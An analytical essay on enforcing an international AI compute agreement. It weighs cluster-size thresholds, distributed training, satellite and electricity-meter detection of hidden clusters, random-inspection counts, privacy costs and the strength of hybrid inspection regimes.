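In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that the results for single performance levels were too erratic to trust, ranging from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The critic also suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the average. Removing them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so they were not the main cause of the high estimate. The estimate could also be off because developers may have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

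The analysis measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match an ability that some model already has. Catch-up can be fast because developers know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). Progress beyond the best existing model lacks both advantages and may be slower. The catch-up rate therefore indicates how soon a small cluster could match today's best models, but it could make surpassing them seem much closer than it is. The time needed to surpass them matters more for MIRI's main concern, superintelligence.

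There is also evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale, with some methods helping large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling.

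If this is right, an agreement that stopped training runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress, because part of the measured gain came from the growth itself. The threefold column in the table would then be too pessimistic. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation, and it covers only the first stage of training, while later stages have contributed much of the recent improvement.

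Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. A negotiator should therefore treat the threefold rate as a convenient middle case, not a measured constant.

### Slowing progress by restricting research

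Because of this problem, the MIRI draft would restrict research as well as chips. It would prohibit work that makes general AI systems more capable or undermines verification. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers.

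These rules would be weakest below the dividing line. Inspectors would see the code for a declared run, but not the code on 16 chips in an undeclared office. A small team could also test new ideas in runs of less than 10^22 FLOP, which would need no approval at any site, although the research itself might be illegal.

Barnett thinks governments need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but expects these to become much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. The 1.5-fold column in the table therefore represents a regime that limits chips and has considerable success in controlling what people and AI systems study.

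### What 10^24 FLOP buys in 2026

In the FLOP thresholds post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. It says the draft's limit would have made two near-frontier models from 2025 illegal, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

By the end of 2026, almost two years after DeepSeek-R1 came out, training a model of the same quality should take much less compute. Two years of threefold progress a year would reduce the requirement to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold and would take 16 H100s about 11 months. With 20-fold progress a year, 10^22 FLOP would be enough, and the same chips would need a week.

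The critic of the catch-up analysis, though sceptical about very fast progress, also expected that a training run within MIRI's limit would probably be enough to match a strong open model from a year earlier. That model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, came out in September 2025 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The critic predicted that by September 2026 some developer would match its benchmark score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80 percent range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

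These models are well behind the best of 2026. The largest known training runs have probably used at least 100 times MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, it would take about four years for 10^24 FLOP to achieve what 10^26 achieves now. It would take a year and a half if the fall were 20-fold each year, and about 11 years if it were 1.5-fold. How long the dividing line delays dangerous models also depends on whether today's largest models are already dangerous. MIRI's researchers judged that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close to some dangerous abilities.

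### Running and adapting finished models

All the calculations so far assume that the danger lies in training a new model. But Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. The MIRI draft allows 1,280 gigabytes of memory in an unmonitored cluster, so an owner could stay below the line and still run one of these models.

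The draft accepts this deliberately, because Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and don't consider existing models dangerous enough to ban. If someone trained a dangerous model anyway, the dividing line would no longer offer much protection. Barnett thinks such a model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. In a hybrid regime, the authorities might know where all the small clusters were, but not which ones were running the model.

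A model can also become more capable when it runs for longer on each problem, as reasoning models do. Barnett points out that if dangerous results required a lot of this computing, they might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. A model that could do AI research would be a more serious problem, since it could improve training methods without a large training run of its own.

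Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, falls between running a model and training one from scratch. The draft bans fine-tuning that uses more than 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from using them, but might be able to stop large modifications.

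The line of 16 H100s protects the fine-tuning rule less well than the ban on large training runs. A cluster of that size can perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, but needs two years for 10^24. To keep the same two-year margin for fine-tuning, the line would have to be at 1.6 H100s. This matters because fine-tuning starts from a model that someone else has already trained with far more computing, so the FLOP added afterwards are a poor measure of how capable the result is.

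### Training one model in several places

The two-year estimate also assumes that a cluster works alone. When several groups of chips train one model in the ordinary way, they share their corrections to the model after every step, so they need fast links, and every group waits for the slowest one.

In DiLoCo, the low-communication method from Google DeepMind, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges. If w is the set of weights they all started from, and w_m is what group m has after its own training, the average change across M groups is

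Δ = (1/M) × Σ (w − w_m)

The system uses this average to update the shared model, taking into account the direction of earlier updates. It then sends the new weights to every group, and the cycle repeats. A later version spreads the traffic more evenly by sending one part of the model at a time.

Those methods still made the groups wait for each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and returns the combined result while the groups continue training. If one group fails, the others keep training.

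The researchers split training among eight groups and compared the results with ordinary training. A model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 on text tests with split training and 70.1 with ordinary training. On image tests, the scores were 58.8 and 58.7. Models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights also performed about as well with either method. Split training needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

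The method coped much better with breakdowns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the eight groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. The groups could also use different generations of chips and run at different speeds. Google wants to train more reliably in large data centres and use spare capacity in distant ones. But the result also gives verifiers less reason to assume that a large training run needs one large set of matching, closely connected chips.

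The experiments were small by the standards of an agreement. A common estimate of a training run's compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For the largest experiment, with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens, this gives 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the MIRI draft would ban. Eight groups inside Google's network, run by engineers who want them to work together, are also very different from many small, hidden clusters. But Douillard and colleagues report that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, so the small size of the experiments is only slightly reassuring.

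### Why a limit per site is not enough

If several holdings below the dividing line can train one model together, the training time falls roughly in proportion to their number, apart from some loss of efficiency. Lowering the line forces a violator to recruit more holdings, but the limit still applies to each holding separately, while the ban on training applies to their combined compute. Modelling by Rahman (2026) suggests that developers could split training runs that exceed the proposed limits across holdings that are each below the line.

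The MIRI draft's shared-work test makes such an arrangement illegal, but the authorities would have to discover it, and each location looks like an ordinary small holding of chips.

Barnett discusses several responses besides a cap on traffic between groups, including a memory limit for unmonitored clusters. This limit might be enough, since in methods such as DiLoCo each group has to hold its own copy of the model. Training takes much more memory than running a model, because the chips also have to store corrections and intermediate results. The 1,280-gigabyte limit in the revised MIRI draft therefore restricts the size of the models that small groups could train together, but doesn't stop them from running existing ones.

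A memory limit, like a limit on speed, may have to fall over time because better methods can make smaller models more capable. If the limit becomes too loose, governments could lower the maximum cluster size, which would require more intrusive tracking. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. Barnett expects that competent adversaries might avoid detection by the providers. The regime Barnett describes would also restrict research on distributed training, but companies and smaller groups are still publishing new methods.

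A hybrid regime registers the chips below the dividing line, so besides limiting the size of each cluster, it could cap the total number of chips that one owner may hold outside declared sites. The MIRI draft has no such cap. The cap would prevent a company from legally collecting hundreds of small clusters, but it would be much less effective against a government that divided the chips among many nominal owners and told them all to run the same job.

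## Setting the dividing line by what inspectors can find

A dividing line of 16 H100-equivalents achieves little if nobody can find an undeclared cluster of 100. Honest owners will report their clusters, but inspectors can visit a dishonest owner's site only after someone has located it. The line can be no higher than the compute needed for a dangerous model, and setting it below the size of the smallest cluster that the authorities can find adds little.

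A hybrid regime also has to continue looking for hidden clusters after its initial search. Thousands of owners may legally keep chips outside declared sites, and someone could gather those chips into a new cluster years later.

### What satellites can show

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how clusters become harder to find as they shrink. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 megawatt. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so cooling equipment is the best clue in a satellite image.

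A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, normally with rows of tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. The building itself needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so rows of them beside a small building are conspicuous. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents produces ten times as much heat and is even easier to spot.

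At 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers are more common. These are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, also found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings, so nothing visible from outside identifies it as a compute cluster.

The main evidence that detection drops sharply below 10 megawatts comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. But the largest of those four was only 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. More effort might reveal smaller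 sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

Other remote methods also have limits. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse them access to its airspace. Vibration and noise sensors can confirm a suspicion about one building but can't search a country. The heavy network traffic of a training run stays inside the site, so monitoring the site's external connections would miss it.

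Electricity records seem more promising because a data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but many sites fit that pattern even at 10 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres of that size worldwide at 335 to 1,325, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A 1-megawatt site has a load similar to that of a large hospital or a cold store. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the United States has millions of electricity customers comparable to a 100-kilowatt site.

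All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that the authorities cannot completely rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Comparing production records with declared chips would at least put an upper limit on the number of chips in a hidden cluster.

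### What electricity meters can show

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) is much more optimistic about finding small clusters, largely because the study considers a government searching its own territory for private violators. That government can use data from its whole electricity grid, whereas a foreign government has to look from outside.

The smallest cluster in the study has 16 H100s. Cooling adds roughly 60 percent to the servers' power use, for a total of about 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs as much electricity as about 20 homes. Parshall therefore considers it very unlikely that such a cluster would be on a residential meter, which leaves around 21 million commercial and industrial meters.

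If the cluster has its own meter, its average load and its load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, make it stand out. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while chips that train around the clock come close to 1. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

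If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have to check about 7,000 buildings without hidden clusters, in addition to any that have them. Inspectors could manage that many, but the sample is mostly university and public buildings, and cold stores and other round-the-clock businesses may be more common elsewhere.

These counts also cast doubt on the claim that millions of customers resemble a 100-kilowatt site. Even with industry included, Parshall finds only about 1.2 million US accounts that average 26 kilowatts or more. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that load size alone doesn't identify an AI cluster, but size and steadiness together narrow the search considerably.

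Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80 percent with smart meters, data analysis and field inspections. But most such cases involve theft or businesses on household tariffs, which utilities have their own reasons to look for. They would have no such reason to look for an AI cluster whose operator pays the bills on a commercial meter, so a regulator would have to order the search.

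### Whether monitoring the power lines is enough

Parshall suggests that the authorities could monitor feeders, the lines that carry power from a local substation to its customers, instead of reading customers' meters. They would look for the jump in load when a cluster switches on. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, each carrying roughly 6 megawatts.

Other loads switch on and off all the time, which makes a cluster's jump in power harder to spot. At a meter carrying about 1 megawatt on the Caltech campus, ordinary daytime jumps reached 30 to 53 kilowatts, more than the cluster's 26. At night, the cluster's jump was seven to eight times the usual fluctuation. Inspectors can remove much of the background by subtracting the readings of all the meters further down the line. At Caltech, this made the cluster's jump stand out by day as well, though the largest ordinary jumps were still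 almost as big.

Clusters are harder to detect on larger supply lines. On a supply carrying about 5 megawatts, close to the size of a typical feeder, a detector that read the total load was no better than chance at noticing a 16-chip cluster switch on. False alarms are also a problem, since one a day on each of 200,000 feeders would come to 6 million a month. Feeder data may help narrow a search, but on this evidence inspectors looking for 16-chip clusters will usually need readings from individual customers.

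About 85 percent of US commercial meters are already smart meters that can record consumption every 15 minutes or hour. These readings are enough to calculate average load and load factor, so the search would need little new equipment.

### How many random visits inspectors need

When a cluster shares a meter with a factory or a hospital, the electricity data show only their combined load. Parshall assumes that inspectors would notice a cluster in the data if it used more than a fifth of the customer's electricity, but would miss a smaller one. Under that assumption, about 235,000 US sites use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip cluster, and inspectors would have to choose among them at random.

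A large training run split across small clusters needs many of them, and inspectors can expose the run by finding just one. Using Rahman's simulator of low-communication training, Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP that has to finish within two years takes about 131 clusters of 16 H100s.

Suppose inspectors visit a fraction f of the 235,000 hosts, each once. Any one cluster escapes with probability 1 − f, and all 131 escape with probability of about (1 − f)^131. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05:

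f = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) ≈ 0.0226

0.0226 × 235,000 ≈ 5,300 visits in two years, or about 2,650 a year

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so this is well within what a government can do.

A smaller run is much harder to catch. At 10^25 FLOP, the violator needs only 13 clusters, and f rises to 0.206. Inspectors then have to make about 24,100 visits a year, nine times as many as for a 10^26 FLOP run.

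The table gives Parshall's results for three sizes of hidden cluster. The numbers of possible hosts for the two larger sizes follow from the visit counts.

| Chips in each hidden cluster | Possible US hosts | Clusters and yearly visits, 10^25 FLOP | Clusters and yearly visits, 10^26 FLOP | Clusters and yearly visits, 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 235,000 | 13 clusters, 24,112 visits | 131 clusters, 2,649 visits | 1,313 clusters, 267 visits |
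| 128 | About 21,000 | 2 clusters, 8,239 visits | 18 clusters, 1,627 visits | 174 clusters, 181 visits |
| 2,048 | About 700 | 1 cluster, 329 visits | 1 cluster, 329 visits | 12 clusters, 77 visits |

Large clusters are easy to find because few places can supply them with power. Parshall's figures imply that only about 1,700 US sites could host 1,024 chips. At 850 visits a year, inspectors could visit all of them within two years, and they wouldn't have to guess how many clusters a violator was using.

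The figures in the table apply only if inspectors know what size of cluster to look for. If they don't, they have to cover every size at once, which takes about 6,700 visits a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP and 40,000 for one of 10^25.

The MIRI draft sets its ban much lower, at 10^24 FLOP. Under Parshall's assumptions, two clusters of 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in two years. The same formula gives about 91,000 visits a year, three times OSHA's total. Random visits are a good way to catch a frontier-sized run split among many small clusters, but a poor way to enforce MIRI's limit.

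The draft's memory limit helps with larger runs because it forces the violator to use a smaller model, which needs more training to reach the same quality. For a 10^26 FLOP run, this raises the number of clusters from 131 to 298 and cuts yearly visits to 1,172.

Why aim for 95 percent? Parshall argues that a rational violator goes ahead only if the chance of getting caught is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

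To deter a violator who values the finished model at nine times the penalty, inspectors need at least a 90 percent chance of detection. Somebody who expects a superintelligence to bring lasting power may value it far more. Raising the chance of detecting a large run takes relatively few extra visits. In the 131-cluster case, about 4,100 visits a year would give a 99 percent chance.

### What the visit numbers assume

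These calculations assume that inspectors find the cluster whenever they visit the right building. If they overlook half the clusters they visit, they need twice as many visits, or about 5,300 a year for the 131 clusters. They could easily miss that many, since around 116,000 US commercial buildings already contain a data-centre room, where an inspector would have to recognise two AI servers among ordinary ones.

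The estimates also depend on inspectors noticing every cluster that uses more than a fifth of its host's electricity. Parshall tested a very simple rule on 804 real meters, flagging any whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20 percent and stayed up for six months. The rule missed 17 to 26 percent of the simulated clusters it should have caught. Inspectors would therefore have to include the customers it did not flag in the pool for random visits, which nearly doubles the number of visits needed. If half the visits also fail, the total is about four times the original estimate, or roughly 10,000 visits a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP and more than 90,000 for one of 10^25.

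The same rule flagged 17 of the 804 meters when there was no cluster. At that rate, it would flag about 26,000 of the 1.2 million US accounts large enough to matter, and checking them would take almost as many visits as OSHA makes in a year. Better methods may have much lower error rates, but Parshall has not yet measured them. These tests use data from only 14 sites and appear in the study's appendices, which Parshall says an AI model wrote.

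Inspectors could make roughly the same number of visits per year even if the deadline were much shorter than two years. Parshall chose two years because, under research restrictions like MIRI's, a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better methods. At today's pace of progress, the longest worthwhile run is four and a half months. To finish in that time, a violator would need about five times as many clusters, which would make up for the shorter time inspectors have to find one.

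Parshall leaves out electricity generated off the grid and assumes that the authorities can trust the meters. That assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's secret cluster, but not when the government itself is the violator, because it can influence the utilities, the data and its own inspectors. The United States could not use these results to check on China unless China let foreign inspectors verify the meters and choose which buildings to enter.

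Estimates of what inspectors can find should therefore differ for private violators and governments. Scher and colleagues likewise rate search methods separately for domestic authorities and foreign verifiers. They rate electricity monitoring as having no value to either group for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer. Parshall's results suggest that this rating is too pessimistic for domestic authorities with access to customers' meters.

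More efficient chips will make the search harder. Sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, while Nvidia's newer B200 chips draw about 18 for the same computing power. If inspectors can find any cluster above a fixed number of kilowatts, the smallest one they can find will contain more computing power each year. Meanwhile, the dividing line will have to fall as training methods improve.

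A register of small holdings would also make violations easier to prove. The MIRI draft has no such register, so an inspector who found 16 H100s in a factory would still have to show that they were being used in a forbidden run. In a hybrid regime, failing to register those chips would itself be a violation. The register would save visits too, since inspectors could see which customers flagged by the meter data had already declared AI chips.

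### What a low line costs small owners

Lowering the line extends inspections to owners who are less able to bear the cost. Large cloud companies already have compliance staff and secure buildings, while a university department may have one technician and a machine room shared with other departments.

Universities would also be among the first owners the authorities found. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to have ready access to records of academic purchases of AI hardware. A low line could therefore bring most university clusters under inspection quickly, while the authorities were still looking for owners with reason to hide. These inspections would add little safety at first, because a secret training run is unlikely at a university that keeps good records and lets many students use its chips.

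Scher and colleagues propose payments that could soften the effect. They rate payment programmes as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, and suggest buying broken chips too, so that nobody repairs them in secret. Payments could cover the price of a server, but it's harder to compensate a research group for sending its data to someone else's building or waiting for a technician there.

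Small firms could face inspections even if they own no AI chips. Inspectors would visit each of the 235,000 possible hosts about once every 90 years on average if they made 2,650 visits a year, or about once every ten years if they made 24,100. Businesses that legitimately run all night, such as cold stores, would also have to explain their electricity use more often.

Hobbyists have less to fear for now. Scher and colleagues write that "very few individuals own more than 16 H100s". They cite only the chips' price, not ownership data, but the claim is plausible, and electricity costs also support it. Running 16 H100s all year takes about 228,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $34,000 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the owner would probably need a second air-conditioning unit.

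Small organisations could cross the line much more easily. Nvidia sells the DGX Station, a desktop computer with a single GB300 chip that is more than twice as fast as an H100. If eight researchers in the same laboratory each had one, they would be over the limit, even if they never connected the machines.

The claim about individuals will also become less true over time, because old H100s will get cheaper and a single new chip will provide more H100-equivalents. If algorithmic progress forces the line down to one or two H100-equivalents, a rule meant for data centres will apply to individual workstations and affect many people outside the data-centre industry.

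### The privacy of meter data

Meter readings taken every 15 minutes can reveal when a family is at home or how many shifts a factory works. Parshall mainly asks what is technically possible and leaves most privacy questions aside, but notes that US law protects commercial customers from searches less strongly than it protects households. Inspectors can sometimes enter business premises with an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a crime.

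A search of this kind can expand, as one did in Sacramento. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the city's municipal utility gave police lists of addresses with high electricity use 90 times to help them find cannabis growers. Between 2014 and 2023, the threshold for appearing on a list fell from 7,000 to 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month. The practice led to a lawsuit.

The later Sacramento threshold equals an average load of 3.8 kilowatts, about as much as two or three H100s with cooling. A search for clusters of 16 can leave out homes, because a home is very unlikely to draw 26 kilowatts, but a search for clusters of two or three has to include them, because electric heating or a car charger can produce a similar load. If training needs fall threefold a year, a dividing line that starts at 16 chips would have to fall to two or three in less than two years. The authorities would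 then have to search tens of millions of household meters or give up on meter data.

Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier to share with other countries. This is reasonable for an aluminium smelter's total consumption, but much less so for detailed readings from millions of businesses, which could reveal trade secrets and show a foreign power which parts of the grid matter most.

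An agreement could reduce the intrusion by having utilities run the search. They would check only commercial and industrial accounts and pass on only the few with a large, steady load that registered AI chips don't account for. Lowering the threshold could require approval from a court or an independent office. These safeguards would do little to help foreign verifiers, who would have to trust the utility's list or see the data behind it.

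### Comparing lines at 16, 1,000 and 10,000

The table compares three dividing lines. The training times are for a single cluster at each line's size and use the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| Dividing line, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Finding an undeclared cluster just above the line | Owners who would have to declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
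| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Domestic authorities can use meter data and visits. Foreign verifiers depend on records and informants. | Many university departments and start-ups, as well as all larger owners |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Domestic authorities can visit every possible host. Satellites are unreliable. | AI and cloud companies and some large research centres |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Satellites usually work if nobody has hidden the site. | Mainly the largest AI and cloud companies |

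Of the three lines, only the one at 16 gives much warning of a run at MIRI's limit. For foreign verifiers looking for clusters of this size, Scher and colleagues rate declarations, sales records, monitoring of the black market and whistleblowers as very useful, but rate satellites as having no value. A violator would need only a cluster or two of this size, perhaps with one technician, so very few people might be able to report it.

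Setting the line at 1,000 chips would remove nearly all of the burden on universities and small firms. It would also be practical against private violators, because inspectors could check every possible host in the United States with fewer than a thousand visits a year. A cluster at the line would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so this line could be a sensible choice for an agreement with a limit at that level. It would be useless for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP unless the authorities could also control what happens in smaller clusters.

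A line at 10,000 is the easiest to verify from abroad and the least intrusive. The number of sites would also be manageable, because the world probably had no more than 1,325 data centres of that size in 2023, many of them without AI chips, though the researchers warn that this estimate is likely to be too low. But a cluster just below the line could exceed MIRI's limit in just over a day, and the authorities would have to rely on remote tracking for clusters worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

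At MIRI's limit, no single line can both leave two years of warning and be high enough for inspectors to reliably find undeclared clusters above it. Two years of warning requires a line near 16 chips, about 600 times smaller than the clusters that satellites can reliably find. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a line of about 16,000 chips would leave the same warning, and foreign governments could find most undeclared sites above it.

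Even that overlap would be brief. If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold a year, the line would have to drop from 16,000 to below 10,000 in about five months to keep the same margin. If research restrictions slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, the drop would take about 14 months. After that, governments checking on each other would have to find clusters smaller than Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect, so they would depend increasingly on chip records, informants and permission to enter each other's buildings.

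## Whether the combination is stronger or weaker than its parts

Wherever negotiators set the size threshold for routine inspection, some useful chips will fall below it. These chips may determine how strong the whole regime is, however good the inspections are elsewhere, or inspection and tracking may make up for each other's faults. The answer depends mainly on how much computing a serious violation needs and whether anyone ever checks the dispersed chips in person.

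### The case that the weaker side decides

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A violator chooses where to cheat.
2. Inspection and tracking cover different chips, so neither backs up the other.
3. Dispersed chips are enough for a serious violation.
4. The regime is therefore only as strong as the tracking.

This extends to a hybrid regime the point from Baker and colleagues that a rational cheat goes for the weakest check.

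Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a hybrid's inspectors have a 0.95 chance of detecting a violation at a declared site, and its remote tracking has a 0.40 chance of detecting a violation that uses dispersed chips. An optional programme of random inspections at small holdings has a 0.50 chance of detecting that second kind of violation, independently of the tracking.

| Regime | Chance of detection at a large site | Chance of detection with dispersed chips | What a careful violator faces |
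|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect large sites and ignore the rest | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Track every chip and inspect none | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hybrid | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hybrid with random inspections of small holdings | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Inspect every holding | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The 0.70 comes from requiring the violator to escape both checks: 1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

In this model, the basic hybrid is exactly as strong as tracking alone, because the violator uses dispersed chips either way. Raising the probability of detection at large sites from 0.95 to 0.99 would not make the hybrid any stronger. But the hybrid is much stronger than a regime that only inspects large sites.

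The differences in the chance of detection affect deterrence. Under Parshall's rule, which compares the violator's gain with the penalty, a 0.40 chance of detection deters someone who values the finished model at up to two thirds of the penalty. A 0.70 chance deters someone who values it at up to 2.3 times the penalty, and a 0.95 chance deters someone who values it at up to 19 times the penalty.

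### How freely a violator can choose

A government could probably choose fairly freely between large sites and dispersed chips. A company with all its chips in one declared site could not, because it would first have to buy more, and the purchases would leave records. Baker and colleagues allow that a violator may take the riskier route if the safer one costs too much. Violators also have to guess their chances of being detected, and a cautious one may overestimate them.

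A government could also split a violation between declared sites and dispersed chips. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and the inspectors at declared sites and the authorities tracking small holdings each look only for violations of that size. If a government did 6 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training at a declared site and the same amount on dispersed chips, neither group would see a violation, but the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as having each group look for violations half as large. This works only if both groups can detect the smaller amount. If they can, splitting the work is a bad idea for the violator, who has to escape both checks and faces a 0.97 chance of detection in the model.

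Large clusters may be harder to verify than small holdings, although the pessimist's argument also assumes the opposite. Governments keep AI chips in military data centres, and Barnett doubts that every government will agree to have those chips tracked. The MIRI draft allows automated checks at sensitive sites. If those checks work badly, the easiest place to cheat could be a military site with 20,000 chips, and better tracking of chips at universities would not prevent that.

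### The case that the methods help each other

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. Most AI compute is in large sites, which inspectors cover.
2. With fewer sites to visit, inspectors can do a better job at each.
3. Size limits cap what a violator gains by defeating a remote check.
4. The methods can overlap, so one can catch what another misses.

There is good evidence that AI chips are concentrated. Barnett agrees that the vast majority, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78 percent) to the companies that owned them.

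But inspecting a high share of the world's AI compute is weak evidence of safety. The 16,000 H100-equivalents that could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years are only 0.03 percent of a world stock of 50 million. Inspectors could cover 99.9 percent of that stock and still leave out enough chips for a prohibited run of this size.

Inspection does work better with fewer sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors monitor known chips individually, so a lower limit on training does not by itself weaken their checks. As a last resort, someone can cut the power to a whole building. But these advantages raise only the 0.95 in the model, not the 0.40.

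Concentrating chips at fewer sites helps with dispersed chips only if the authorities use the savings to inspect those chips instead of cutting the inspection budget. At the staffing level of US nuclear plants, holding a million H100s at ten sites instead of 1,000 would require 1,980 fewer resident inspectors. If 100 of those inspectors each visited one small holding a week, they would make 5,200 visits a year.

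### When size limits cap the gain

Defeating a remote check on 16 chips gives a violator only 16 chips. To use more, the violator has to defeat the checks on many holdings and make those holdings work together, which becomes less efficient as their number grows. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that the hardware for a two-year training run spread across holdings of at most 16 H100-equivalents each would cost $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

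The size limit is therefore a serious obstacle at 10^26 FLOP but barely matters at 10^24. Rahman's cheapest arrangement for 10^26 FLOP needs about 4,700 holdings. If small owners legally held 100,000 H100-equivalents in 6,250 holdings, as in the earlier example, a violator would have to recruit three quarters of the holdings to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only two to reach 10^24.

Parshall also used Rahman's simulator to estimate inspection visits, but assumed only 131 holdings for 10^26 FLOP. The gap between 131 and 4,700 shows how much these results depend on the simulator's settings. If the higher number is more accurate, random visits would work much better against large runs than Parshall calculated.

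This largely settles the disagreement about whether dispersed chips are enough for a serious violation. The pessimist is right that they are enough under an agreement with MIRI's limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP or higher, the optimist has a good case that they are not enough for now, provided that the authorities limit the number of dispersed chips and training methods don't improve too quickly.

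### What random inspections add

Small holdings can still have some inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips throughout their lives, from the factory to certified destruction. They expect this to work even against training spread over small clusters, which satellites cannot find.

A register makes sampling much cheaper, because inspectors can draw from a list of owners instead of from every building that could hide a cluster. Parshall's formula shows how many of the 6,250 registered holdings inspectors would have to visit during a run for a 0.50 chance of reaching at least one that takes part:

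- for a run of 10^24 FLOP on two holdings, they have to visit 29 percent of owners, or about 1,830;
- for a run of 10^25 FLOP on the 34 holdings in Rahman's estimate, they have to visit 2 percent, or about 126.

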